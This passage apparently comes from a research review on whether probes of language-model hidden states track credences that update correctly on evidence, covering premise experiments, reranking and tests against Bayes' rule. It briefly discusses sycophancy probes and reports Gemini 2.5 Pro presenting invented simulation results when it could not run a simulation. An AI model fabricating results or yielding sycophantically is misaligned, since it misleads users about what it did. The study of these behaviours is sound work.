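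A change in conversation format can produce this kind of drift. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a frozen probe for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. The researchers trained it on single-turn prompts, and its threshold did not carry over to conversations where the user challenged the model in a later turn. Tran tried to test the effect of the conversation by rerunning the answers without it, but couldn't reproduce the stored hidden states closely enough to draw a conclusion.

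After the user objected and gave a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65, this time on questions left out of the fitting. Drift can't fully explain this, because adding the same amount to every reading's log odds would have left the ranking unchanged. The AUROC of P(True) barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.86, so the model's outputs still separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and the probe no longer captured some of that information. Tran attributes the loss to persistence, but it may only reflect readings that didn't fall far enough on the 30 answers that had just changed from right to wrong. These figures follow an objection, so they don't show that asking again would damage the ranking.

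One can test persistence more directly by training a probe to predict it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee trained a probe on the hidden state after the challenge, using only wrong answers, to predict which ones the model would keep, and then applied it to right answers. With short replies, the probe predicted somewhat better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.69 across three models. With replies of up to 1,024 tokens, AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.60, and the probe added no predictive power beyond the model's initial confidence.

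So hidden states carry some general signal about whether a model will keep its answer, at least when it has little room to reason. A researcher could test whether Tran's probe picks up this signal by training both kinds of probe on the same model and comparing how they respond to the same messages.

### Which evidence repaired the errors

Asking again until the fifth turn corrected only two of Tran's 81 repeated errors, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of the repeated errors and 62% of the repeated right answers. The higher rate on errors suggests that some uncertainty about them remained, even though the probe's reading had gone up.

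The stubbornness may depend on how briefly the model has to answer. In Lee's experiments, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers after a bare challenge when replies were limited to 96 tokens, and 43% when the limit was 1,024. Tran asked for brief answers and didn't test prompts that encouraged reasoning. This complicates the document test, because a model that reasons at length may change its answer without any new evidence.

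Tran also tested real evidence on four models, giving each a single sentence retrieved from documents about the question. Top-ranked sentences that contained the answer corrected 90 of 111 errors, while those that didn't corrected 20 of 330. This gap could reflect retrieval quality, so Tran also compared the best-ranked sentence that contained the answer with the best-ranked sentence that didn't. Sentences with the answer corrected 67–76% of errors, and those without it corrected 2–12%.

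A retrieved sentence that contains the answer usually supports it too, so this doesn't show that the models respond just to the answer string appearing. Testing them on a sentence that names the answer but denies it would separate the effect of the string from the effect of the support.

The sentences without the answer also cut accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78% on questions the models had been getting right. This is therefore another case where a correctness probe's reading should fall even without evidence against the original answer.

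### Ranking documents by the change in confidence

If a document raises the probability that a model will answer correctly, a search system should prefer it. Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking*, built a method on this idea. They trained a small classifier to predict whether Llama3-8B would answer a question correctly, using 1,000 questions it got right without documents and 1,000 it got wrong. The classifier read the middle layer just before the answer. They then applied it to a larger set of questions, with and without retrieved passages, and computed, for each passage:

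change = confidence(question + passage) − confidence(question)

For each question, Jin and colleagues used up to five passages with the largest rises as positive examples and up to five with the largest falls as negative ones. They finetuned a reranker, a separate model that reorders search results, on these examples.

On held-out questions, the finetuned reranker put a positive passage first 91.2% of the time, up from 86.0% before finetuning. The labels came from the same classifier, so this shows only that the reranker learned to predict the classifier's output. But the original reranker, which had been trained to judge relevance without using Llama3-8B's hidden states, also usually chose a passage that had raised the classifier's confidence. The changes in confidence must therefore depend largely on what the passages are about.

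The accuracy of the final answers is a more independent test. With three passages per question, the finetuned reranker raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 62.2% to 66.9%, but a much larger reranker without this finetuning reached 68.8%. The finetuned reranker's gains in the other three settings were between 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear benefit, but the confidence labels were designed for Llama.

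These results suggest that passages that raise the classifier's confidence often help the model answer. Part of the gain may come from the reranker's extra training on passages from Natural Questions. Jin and colleagues didn't compare it with a reranker finetuned on those passages using ordinary relevance labels.

Even a much larger gain wouldn't show that the classifier decodes a credence. A detector for whether a passage contains an answer could also rank passages well, and so could an outside judge who knew which passages tend to help. The method also doesn't test whether confidence in a fixed answer falls when a passage contradicts that answer.

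Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CAR*, made the same before-and-after comparison without using hidden states. They measured confidence by how well a model's sampled answers agreed in meaning, and moved passages up the ranking if agreement rose and down if it fell. This improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 5.5% on average in their main experiments. They explicitly don't treat agreement as a calibrated probability of being correct. A passage can make a model's answers more consistent, and so rank higher, without making the answers correct.

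## Testing probes that read whether a statement is true

Truth-value probes avoid the problem of the model changing its answer. Schouten and colleagues used them in probably the most direct version of the document test so far, although their documents are only a few sentences long.

### Two datasets and five conditions

The experiments used Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b, and two versions of OLMo-7b, one with instruction tuning and one without. All four are open models and are old by current standards.

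The first dataset, EntailmentBank, consists of school science questions, each with short facts, or premises, that lead to the right answer. One question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. The statement to be judged gives one of the two months as the answer. The premises entail the statement if it gives December and contradict it if it gives June.

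The second dataset, SNLI, pairs a picture's caption with a statement about the same picture, which the model isn't shown. Some captions entail their statements, as "Four children are playing in some water" entails that the children are wet, and others contradict them.

Each statement appeared in five conditions. For a question about whether a tree's trunk mainly provides air or support, they were:

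| Condition | Text between the question and the statement |
|---|---|
| No premise | None |
| Affirmed | "A trunk is a part of a tree for supporting the tree" is correct |
| Negated | The same sentence is incorrect |
| Unrelated | "Role means function" is correct |
| Scrambled | The original sentence with its letters replaced at random is correct |

Most EntailmentBank questions have two or three premises, and each condition changes all of a question's premises together. In SNLI, the prompt mentions a second, unrelated picture, which the unrelated and scrambled captions describe.

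### Prior, conditional and marginal belief

Let Q be the premise and H the statement. A model could hold three kinds of belief about H. Its prior belief is P(H), its credence without the premise. Its conditional belief is P(H|Q), its credence if the premise is true. Its marginal belief takes account of its own doubts about the premise, by averaging over the two possibilities:

P(H|Q) × P(Q) + P(H|not Q) × P(not Q)

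By the probability calculus, this sum equals P(H), so the marginal belief equals the prior. The useful distinction is therefore whether the model accepts the prompt's assertion of Q and moves to P(H|Q), or ignores the assertion, relies on its own opinion of Q and stays at P(H).

Suppose the model's credence in the claim that a trunk mainly provides support would be 0.80 if the premise were true and 0.30 if it were false. If its credence in the premise is 0.20, accepting the premise doubles its credence in the claim, from 0.40 to 0.80. But if its credence in the premise is already 0.99, accepting the premise raises its credence in the claim only from 0.795 to 0.80.

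This matters for EntailmentBank because a model may well have learned during training that New York is in the northern hemisphere. A perfect reasoner would hardly respond to being told this again, but real reasoners overlook consequences of what they know, and a familiar premise can remind them. A rise on EntailmentBank may therefore be closer to the effect of a hint than of new evidence. SNLI captions give the model information it couldn't have had, so they are more like the documents in the *Fight Club* case.

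### The premise effect and four error scores

The premise effect, PE, is the reading with the affirmed premise minus the reading with no premise. It should be positive for entailed statements and negative for contradicted ones. Schouten and colleagues then define four errors, each as a multiple of the premise effect:

E1 = |p(scrambled) − p(none)| / |PE|

E2 = |p(unrelated) − p(none)| / |PE|

E3 = [p(negated) − p(none)] / PE, or 0 if this is negative

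E4 = |p(negated) − p(affirmed)| / |PE|

E1 and E2 measure how much the probe's reading responds to text that should make no difference. A score of 1 means the irrelevant text moved the reading as far as the real premise did.

E3 and E4 correspond to the two ways a model can treat an assertion. If the model takes assertions as true, denying a supporting premise should leave the statement no more likely than it was with no premise, so E3 should be zero. If the model relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, affirming or denying the premise in the prompt should make no difference, so E4 should be zero. The lowest possible sum of E3 and E4 is 1, so they can't both be zero.

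Take the statement that a trunk mainly provides support, with these invented readings:

| Condition | Reading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No premise | 0.60 | |
| Affirmed | 0.80 | PE = 0.20 |
| Scrambled | 0.64 | E1 = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Unrelated | 0.50 | E2 = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50 |
| Negated | 0.65 | E3 = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 and E4 = 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75 |

Here E3 and E4 add up to 1 because the negated reading lies between the other two. If the negated reading were 0.45, E3 would be 0 and E4 would be 1.75. That is acceptable for a model that takes assertions as true, since losing a reason to believe a statement can make it less likely. If the negated reading were 0.90, E3 would be 1.5 and E4 would be 0.5. Neither way of treating assertions can justify that result, because denying the premise would have supported the statement more than affirming it.

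### Readings mostly moved in the right direction

The table gives results for Llama2-7b on EntailmentBank, using statements held out from training. Each probe comes from the layer where it was most accurate. The first row is the output-probability baseline.

| Reading | Trained with premises? | Entailed, affirmed | Entailed, negated | Contradicted, negated | Contradicted, affirmed | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
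| Output probability | – | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Mass-mean | No | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| CCR | No | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Mass-mean | Yes | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CCR | Yes | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

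Probes scored entailed statements high and contradicted ones low after an affirmed premise, even when the probes were trained without premises. Logistic regression gave entailed statements 0.78 and contradicted ones 0.24, but CCR barely separated the two.

Bare statements averaged about 0.50, but that average seems to cover entailed and contradicted statements together. In EntailmentBank the entailed statements are also the true ones, so a working truth probe should have scored them above 0.50 even without premises. The premises therefore probably raised the entailed statements' scores by less than 0.28.

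Comparing affirmed with negated premises avoids this problem because the statements stay the same. For the logistic regression probe trained without premises, denying the premises lowered the probe's output from 0.78 to 0.59 for entailed statements and raised it from 0.24 to 0.41 for contradicted ones. The prompt changed only from "correct" to "incorrect", so neither the topic nor the words inside the premise can explain the shift.

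The readings show no sign of a general pull towards repeated wording. The premise and the statement both end in "correct" or "incorrect", so a premise that ends in "correct" could make a second "correct" seem more natural. That would raise the readings of entailed and contradicted statements alike, but the two kinds together average 0.51 with affirmed premises and 0.50 with negated ones.

Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer where the premise didn't affect the probe's output but the probe still classified statements better than chance, since such a layer might hold the model's prior belief. They found none in Llama2-7b, however they trained the probes. The prior could still be present along some other direction, but these probes don't detect it once a premise is in the context.

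### Irrelevant premises moved them too

In most cases, irrelevant text moved the readings of probes trained without premises about as far as the real premise did. For logistic regression, scrambled premises had 1.04 times the effect of the real premise, and unrelated ones had 0.90 times the effect. Training with premises lowered these ratios to between 0.51 and 0.67.

Llama2-13b was no better. Its logistic regression probe scored 1.80 and 1.45 when trained without premises, and 0.54 and 0.48 when trained with them.

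Some of the movement on EntailmentBank may be reasonable, because its "unrelated" premises come from the same area of science as the question. For one question, the right answer is that precipitation and infiltration help form caves and sinkholes. Its unrelated premises include the facts that more rainfall speeds up chemical weathering and that "rainfall means precipitation". A reader could fairly count these as weak support. SNLI's unrelated captions describe a different picture, so they give no such support. Probes trained without premises still had E2 scores between 0.92 and 1.13 there on Llama2-7b, so accidental relevance can't be the main explanation.

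### Problems with the scores

E1 and E2 use absolute changes, so they count random movement as a response. Suppose the real premise always raises a reading by 0.10, while irrelevant premises raise some readings and lower others, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of 0.125. Their average absolute change is then also 0.10, which gives a score of 1, even though only the real premise shifts the average reading across many statements.

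For this reason, a score near 1 means different things for different probes. The CCR probe trained without premises gave entailed statements 0.55 and contradicted ones 0.45, so most of its movement in every condition may be noise. Logistic regression had a similar E1 but separated the two kinds of statement by 0.54, a gap that noise doesn't produce. Random movement still counts against reading the output as a credence, since gibberish shouldn't shift a credence in either direction, but it is a milder fault than a systematic response to irrelevant text. The published averages don't show which of the two occurred, because they cover only the bare, affirmed and negated conditions.

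A second problem with dividing by the premise effect is that the effect is often small because the model was already confident. A premise that takes a reading from 0.50 to 0.75 and one that takes it from 0.97 to 0.99 have almost the same effect in log odds, about 1.1. But if an irrelevant sentence moves each reading by 0.02, the first statement gets a score of 0.08 and the second gets 1. Schouten and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving the most extreme values out of their averages, but a confident model will still get worse scores than an uncertain one. This may be why the larger Llama scored worse, since it had probably learned more of the science in training.

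Dividing by the gap between entailed and contradicted readings also makes the improvement from training with premises harder to interpret. Multiplying E1 by half that gap gives a rough estimate of the movement itself, though an average of ratios isn't the ratio of the averages. When training includes premises, the estimated movement caused by scrambled text falls from 0.28 to 0.21 for logistic regression, but rises from 0.14 to 0.18 for mass-mean probes and from 0.05 to 0.19 for CCR. So the better scores seem to come mainly from a stronger response to real premises, and only logistic regression appears to have become less sensitive to scrambled text.

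Scrambled premises are also an odd control. The prompt presents a string such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" as correct, which is unlike anything in the probe's training data and probably rare in the model's. Random letters also tend to split into more tokens than English words, which lengthens the prompt. An unusual hidden state can fall almost anywhere along a probe's direction, so E1 may largely measure how the probe responds to strange input. E2 is the more useful score, particularly on SNLI.

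More recent models look somewhat better, though on a different measure. Adarsh and colleagues compared relevant passages with filler across 160 combinations of model, dataset and type of filler. In 143 of them, the relevant passage rotated or lengthened the truth vector significantly more than the filler did. Ten of the 17 exceptions came from Qwen3-4B. The differences were often small, such as an increase of only 0.01 in relative length. The measure also can't show how far a frozen probe's reading would have moved. But the results suggest that these models process relevant text differently from filler, even if a probe's output doesn't always show it.

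### Denied premises and the SNLI anomaly

The oddest result came from SNLI, where denying a caption moved the probe's readings further in the direction the caption supported than affirming it did. With the logistic regression probe trained without premises, at its most accurate layer in Llama2-7b, entailed statements averaged 0.67 after an affirmed caption and 0.75 after a denied one, while contradicted statements averaged 0.32 and 0.24. The mass-mean probe showed a smaller effect in the same direction.

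Schouten and colleagues connect the anomaly to cues in the wording of SNLI statements. Adding a caption of any kind might strengthen a probe's response to these cues. The probe might instead respond to whether the statement fits the scene in the caption. "The children are wet" fits a scene of children playing in water, whether or not the prompt then calls the description incorrect. Such a probe would resemble the string detector in the *Fight Club* case. This behavior would explain why affirmed and denied captions had similar effects, but not why the effects of denied captions were larger.

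The anomaly depends on the layer and the model. Seven layers later, the same kind of probe gave entailed statements 0.65 after affirmed captions and 0.57 after denied ones, which is the expected order. Llama2-13b also showed this order at its most accurate layer, but the gap was small (0.68 and 0.66). A researcher who looked at only one layer could therefore have reached either conclusion about the effect of a denial.

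Training with captions corrected the order, but denials still had surprisingly little effect. The logistic regression probe for Llama2-7b now gave entailed statements 0.93 after affirmed captions and 0.77 after denied ones. The 0.77 is partly defensible, since denying that a picture shows four children in the water may suggest that it shows something similar. On EntailmentBank, the figures were 0.92 and 0.60, so denials removed most of the support there.

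One would expect the reverse from a credence. A model knows some science, which gives it grounds to disregard a prompt that calls "Fog is made of water droplets" incorrect, but it has no independent knowledge of the picture a caption describes and so has good reason to accept a denial of the caption. The error scores show the same reversal. For the probes trained with premises, E3 was at most 0.08 on EntailmentBank and between 0.47 and 0.68 on SNLI, while E4 was above 1 on EntailmentBank and at most 0.60 on SNLI. One possible reason is that EntailmentBank prompts usually deny two or three premises in a row, which may make the denial harder to overlook. If so, the difference comes from the prompt format rather than from what the model knows.

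Schouten and colleagues compared the ratio of E3 to E4 in OLMo-7b with and without instruction tuning, using probes trained on EntailmentBank without premises. In the later layers, E4 was larger relative to E3 in the tuned version, so its readings depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. They suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when these conflict with its own evaluation. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of models, and the ratio can change a lot when one of the errors is close to zero.

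### Is the probe or the model at fault?

When a meaningless sentence changes a probe's reading, the model's confidence may have changed, or the sentence may have moved the hidden state along the probe's direction for some other reason.

The output probabilities suggest that the errors come at least partly from the model. These probabilities don't depend on a trained probe, yet on EntailmentBank their error scores were almost the same as those of the logistic regression probe trained without premises (0.96 and 0.90 for Llama2-7b). This fits the earlier finding that irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence and its accuracy. If irrelevant text does make a model less sure of its answers, an accurate probe should show this. The model would then have either a credence that responds to irrelevant text or no credence at all.

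The results also seem to depend on the probe. On the same hidden states, probes trained with premises responded more strongly to real premises, relative to irrelevant ones, than other probes did. So the hidden states contained information about relevance that the other probes missed. Failures can also be limited to particular layers. In Jayabahu's ally-and-rival game, among the models examined layer by layer, the probes that ranked rival trials backwards at the final layer ranked them perfectly at some earlier layers. The prompt states the secret, though, so a successful probe may have been reading a retained copy of it, which is simpler than determining what follows from a premise.

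In a similar experiment, the researcher could train an extra probe on a mixture of all five conditions and see whether its readings still move when the premise is irrelevant. If they do, there may be no stable linear signal to find; otherwise, the model has one that the frozen probe is missing. The extra probe couldn't replace the frozen one in the main test, because it would have been trained to ignore irrelevant text.

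Changing the prompt format can also shift a probe's readings without affecting its ability to separate true statements from false ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain statements and applied it to the same kind of statement in a chat format. The probe still separated true statements from false ones almost as well as a probe could in that format, but its readings were offset, so the paper reports the gap between statements instead of absolute values. Such an offset should mostly cancel in the combined readings that Schouten and colleagues used, so it is unlikely to account for the movement that E1 and E2 record.

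Both papers also recognise that a truth probe may not be reading the model's own belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that it could track coherence or likelihood instead. That would make the premise experiments hard to interpret, because a statement that follows from the previous sentence is usually also a more coherent continuation of the text. Schouten and colleagues accept that a model's apparent beliefs could be a record of what people commonly believe, but they consider their results useful either way. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand inconsistent output, but it isn't enough to decide whether the probe's reading is a credence.

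### Changing the premise's representation instead of its text

The second experiment changed the model's hidden states instead of the prompt, using Llama2-13b and EntailmentBank. In layers 8 to 14, Schouten and colleagues moved the hidden states at the word "correct" after each affirmed premise, and at the full stop that followed, towards "false" along a probe's direction. They always moved them by the distance between the average true statement and the average false one. They then measured the later statement along the same direction.

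Decoded confidence fell for entailed statements and rose for contradicted ones, as it would if the model had become less sure of the premise. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for entailed statements. Mass-mean and CCR directions had a larger effect than the logistic regression direction, consistent with Marks and Tegmark's finding that mass-mean directions were better at changing a model's verdicts.

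The most important part of this result is that decoded confidence fell for entailed statements but rose for contradicted ones. Later tokens can copy information from earlier ones, so pushing a premise towards "false" could have lowered confidence in both kinds of statement. Because it didn't, the effect must depend on how the statement relates to the premise. Predicting difficulty or detecting an answer string can't explain this, because the text was identical with and without the intervention.

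Ten points is a modest effect compared with that of denying the premises in the text. In Llama2-13b, denying them lowered the score of entailed statements from 0.72 to 0.57 on the mass-mean probe trained without premises, and from 0.86 to 0.58 on the one trained with them. But the intervention changed only two token positions per premise, and information about the premise was still available to the model at the others. We would expect a partial effect if the direction is one of several routes by which premises influence later statements, and Schouten and colleagues claim no more than that.

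Pushing the premise equally far in a random direction would be a useful further control. The experiment also measured the result with a probe rather than in the model's answers, so it shows only that one representation of truth affects another. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires an effect on what the model writes. Other experiments come closer to that standard, including Marks and Tegmark's and one in which Adarsh and colleagues reliably flipped models' outputs by steering along their truth vectors.

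### A more favourable assessment

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes, the family of mental states that includes belief, at least on some standard philosophical accounts. One such account is minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does, such as guiding behaviour and combining with other states, not because of what it is made of.

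They applied linear probes both to the hidden states and to the outputs of single attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. A hidden state adds together the outputs of all the heads so far, along with much else. The results were particularly encouraging for heads. Training on varied data also produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires.

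The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that moving hidden states along a truth direction has the expected effects. Both also found problems with coherence, which Mendozza and Søgaard tested with calibrated probes and by transferring probes between datasets. A coherent set of credences wouldn't change because of random letters or a caption for another picture.

These accounts differ mainly in what they require of a belief. None of the four standards that Mendozza and Søgaard used requires a representation to respond correctly to new evidence, so a model could meet all of them and still have E1 and E2 scores near 1. On Helton's or Flores's account, that response is part of what makes a state a belief, so the premise experiments would matter more. An obvious next step is to repeat those experiments with probes on individual attention heads. If irrelevant text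 mainly disturbs parts of the hidden state that are unrelated to truth, the output of a probe on the right head might change in response to the real premise and hardly change for the others.

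## Checking the size of the shift against Bayes' rule

A probe's reading can move in the right direction by the wrong amount. If a source that is right nine times in ten denies that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, a credence of 0.80 should fall to 0.31. A reading that fell only from 0.80 to 0.78 would pass a test of direction but fit Bayes' rule badly. To test the amount, the researcher needs an estimate of the evidence's strength that doesn't come from the probe.

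### Working out the expected shift

Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. We can use evidence from a process where these probabilities are known, such as a coin or a source with a stated accuracy, or measure the probabilities the model assigns in separate runs. Only the first method tests whether the model weighs evidence correctly. A model could pass the second with inaccurate probabilities, as long as its confidence shifts consistently with them.

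Weak evidence is the most useful, because strong evidence quickly pushes readings close to 0 or 1, where differences are hard to see. Suppose each source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. Each "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and adds 0.41 to the log odds:

| Documents | Expected change in log odds | A credence of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" | +0.41 | 0.60 |
| Five independent "yes" reports | +2.03 | 0.88 |
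| Five rewordings of one "yes" report | +0.41 | 0.60 |
| Three "yes" and two "no" reports, in any order | +0.41 | 0.60 |

With enough claims and documents, the researcher can plot the observed shifts against the expected ones. For a credence measured without error, the points would lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the model underreacts to evidence. If the line doesn't pass through the origin, adding text shifts the decoded confidence regardless of the text's content.

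### Consistency between token probabilities

Most quantitative tests so far use a model's outputs, not probe readings. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took all the quantities in Bayes' rule from token probabilities. In one example, the speaker has been discussing literature and says "My favourite author is". The model's probabilities for "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" give the prior odds. The likelihoods are its probabilities, after each name, for the evidence that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". When the context includes that evidence, its probabilities for the two names give the posterior odds.

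Suppose the model assigns "social observers" four times as much probability after Austen as after Shakespeare. The evidence should then multiply the odds on Austen by four, which is a shift of 1.39 in log odds. If the odds only double, the observed shift is 0.69, half the shift implied by the model's own likelihoods.

Imran and colleagues did this for 6,460 combinations of authors or other options, evidence and conversation. The models had no instruction tuning. The table shows four of them, with the squared correlation added:

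| Model | Correlation of expected and observed shifts | Slope | Shifts in the right direction | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3, 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14.8 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% | 0.55 |

Larger models were more consistent: across all the models, the correlation in the second column rose closely with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But correlation ignores scale, so a model that made every shift half the size Bayes' rule requires would still score 1. The slopes were all below 0.5. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama's slope of 0.46, the article that should lower a credence from 0.80 to 0.31 would lower it only to about 0.59.

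Some of the shortfall may come from the measurement. The probability of a phrase like "social observers" depends on its wording as well as its meaning, which adds random error to the expected shifts and flattens the slope. If a model updated perfectly and this were the only error, the slope would equal the squared correlation. The slopes of the three larger models are only slightly below their squared correlations, so measurement error could explain most of the apparent underreaction. Imran and colleagues also found lower slopes where the evidence phrases were less probable, and suggest the shortfall is related to how improbable these phrases were compared with the names. Error in the expected shifts can also reverse the sign of small ones, so the true share of shifts in the wrong direction may be lower than the measured quarter.

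### Stated probabilities

Irrelevant evidence should leave a credence unchanged, so testing its effect doesn't require estimating a likelihood ratio. Kim and colleagues found that irrelevant passages lowered GPT-4o's average stated confidence on all three question sets. On science questions, confidence fell from 0.925 to 0.861, a drop of 0.69 in log odds, as if the irrelevant passage had been evidence against the answer with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Passages that conflicted with the answer lowered confidence slightly less, to 0.875. GPT-3.5-turbo also became less confident with irrelevant passages, except on math word problems, where its confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.765.

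These averages cover whatever answer the model gave each time, so they may partly reflect changed answers. Irrelevant passages from a completely different field affected confidence less than those about another question in the same field. In the tests of evidence strength, stronger evidence significantly raised stated confidence but didn't raise token probabilities, so even the ordering of strong and weak evidence depended on how the researchers measured confidence.

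A harder test gives the model everything it needs to calculate the right answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein classes, gave the model the prior probability of each class and the exact distributions behind every experiment, then reported experimental results one at a time. They scored the model's stated probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the correct ones. The divergence is zero for a perfect match and grows fastest when the model almost rules out something that is still likely.

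Without reasoning, all five models Filbry and colleagues tested diverged substantially from an ideal Bayesian agent after a few experiments. By the end, the probability they gave to the true class was more than 30 percentage points below the agent's. The models also did poorly in a game of Twenty Questions, where the researchers built the reference from the model's own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. The models' confidence was therefore inconsistent with their own judgements.

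Reasoning nearly eliminated the error in the simpler protein worlds, and one model, Gemma-4-31B, matched the ideal agent there. In harder worlds, where the likelihoods had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and reported invented results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and its error fell close to zero. The finding of general violations therefore applies to models that answer immediately. Calculating a posterior in writing shows that a model can apply Bayes' rule, but not whether a hidden state held the right credence before the calculation.

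Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books, which are sets of stated probabilities that guarantee a loss to anyone who bets according to them. For example, giving 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite means paying 1.10 for two bets that together return 1 whatever happens. When they elicited the probabilities in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced a Dutch book in more than half of the 30 scenarios. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

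The document test resembles separate conversations more closely, because the readings with and without a document come from separate runs. Some of the difference between the two readings may be inconsistency unrelated to the document. The researcher can estimate this inconsistency by rewording the statement without adding evidence and measuring how much the reading changes.

### Copies, accumulation and order

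Five rewordings of one report should count about as much as the original. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested this with contested yes-or-no questions such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each model first answered without documents. Naphade then added up to ten passages that opposed its answer. These were either different web passages or rewordings of a single one. The table shows how often the answer changed, and how many passages it took on average when it did:

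| Model | Changed by different passages | Changed by rewordings | Different passages needed | Rewordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Rewordings changed more answers than different passages did in every model, though they took more passages to do so. In Llama, different passages worked better when there were one or two, and rewordings overtook them as the number grew. Naphade concludes that the models respond to repetition as if it were agreement.

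Counting rewordings as separate reports is partly reasonable, since Naphade removed the sources' names and several people could have written them. But that can't explain why the rewordings changed *more* answers than independent passages did. The quality of the writing might explain it, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewordings, while the independent passages came straight from websites, and Naphade's labelling models had rated about three quarters of the whole collection as weak evidence. Ruling this out would require GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the independent passages too.

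When the prompt already contained one passage on each side, rewordings lost much of their advantage in Llama, but they were still more persuasive in some of the smaller models.

When Naphade asked the models to reason, the average probability of "yes" changed by less than half a percentage point, which seems to conflict with Filbry and colleagues' results. But the request came after the models had answered, so the reasoning could justify an existing answer. The questions also had no exact solution to calculate.

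Genuinely separate pieces of evidence can also count for less than they should. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) measured how Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour changed as its prompt included more examples. In simplified form, the fitted curve was:

log odds = b + g × N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b is the starting log odds, and g is the strength of one example. If α is zero, every example adds the same amount, as independent evidence should. If α were 0.5, a hundred examples would count only ten times as much as one. The model's behaviour followed a curve of this shape, with diminishing returns. This may be reasonable, because examples of the same behaviour are rarely independent, and a careful reader would also learn less from the hundredth than from the first.

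The order of documents doesn't affect a Bayesian reader's credence if the order carries no information. In Naphade's tests with one passage on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the passage supporting it came first. Llama2-7B showed a much larger effect in the opposite direction in Xie and colleagues' experiments, so researchers can't correct for order by subtracting the same amount every time.

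### Why equal readings can respond differently

Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses and another has landed heads twenty times in forty. An observer who starts with no view about a coin's bias, and has seen k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss this probability of heads:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins. If each lands heads once more, it rises to 0.60 for the first coin but only to 0.51 for the second.

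Bayes' rule holds for both coins, but the new toss has a different likelihood ratio for each. As evidence that the *next* toss will be heads, it has a ratio of 1.5 for the first coin and 1.05 for the second. A toss helps predict the next one because it is evidence about the coin's bias, and forty earlier tosses have already largely established the second coin's bias.

Two people with a credence of 0.80 about a fixed fact, such as who directed *Fight Club*, should respond equally to an article if they agree on how reliable it is and how much it depends on evidence they already have. They may reasonably respond differently if one of them has already read the database the article copied. So if two equal decoded confidences shift by different amounts, that is a sign of a fault only when the researcher knows that the same evidence is behind both.

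### Measuring evidence weight

*Same Answer, Different Future* reports a test in which a model sees either a sequence of coin tosses, written as a string of Hs and Ts, or just the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same information for predicting the next toss. The researchers separate a belief's content, which is its current prediction, from its evidence weight, which is how many new observations that prediction is worth.

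To measure the weight, they vary the share of heads in the old evidence (π), add m new tosses, and vary the share of heads in those (κ). They then fit:

new prediction = c + a·π + S·κ

Here a is how strongly the new prediction still depends on the old evidence, S is how strongly it depends on the new tosses, and c is a constant. The weight is:

w = m × a / S

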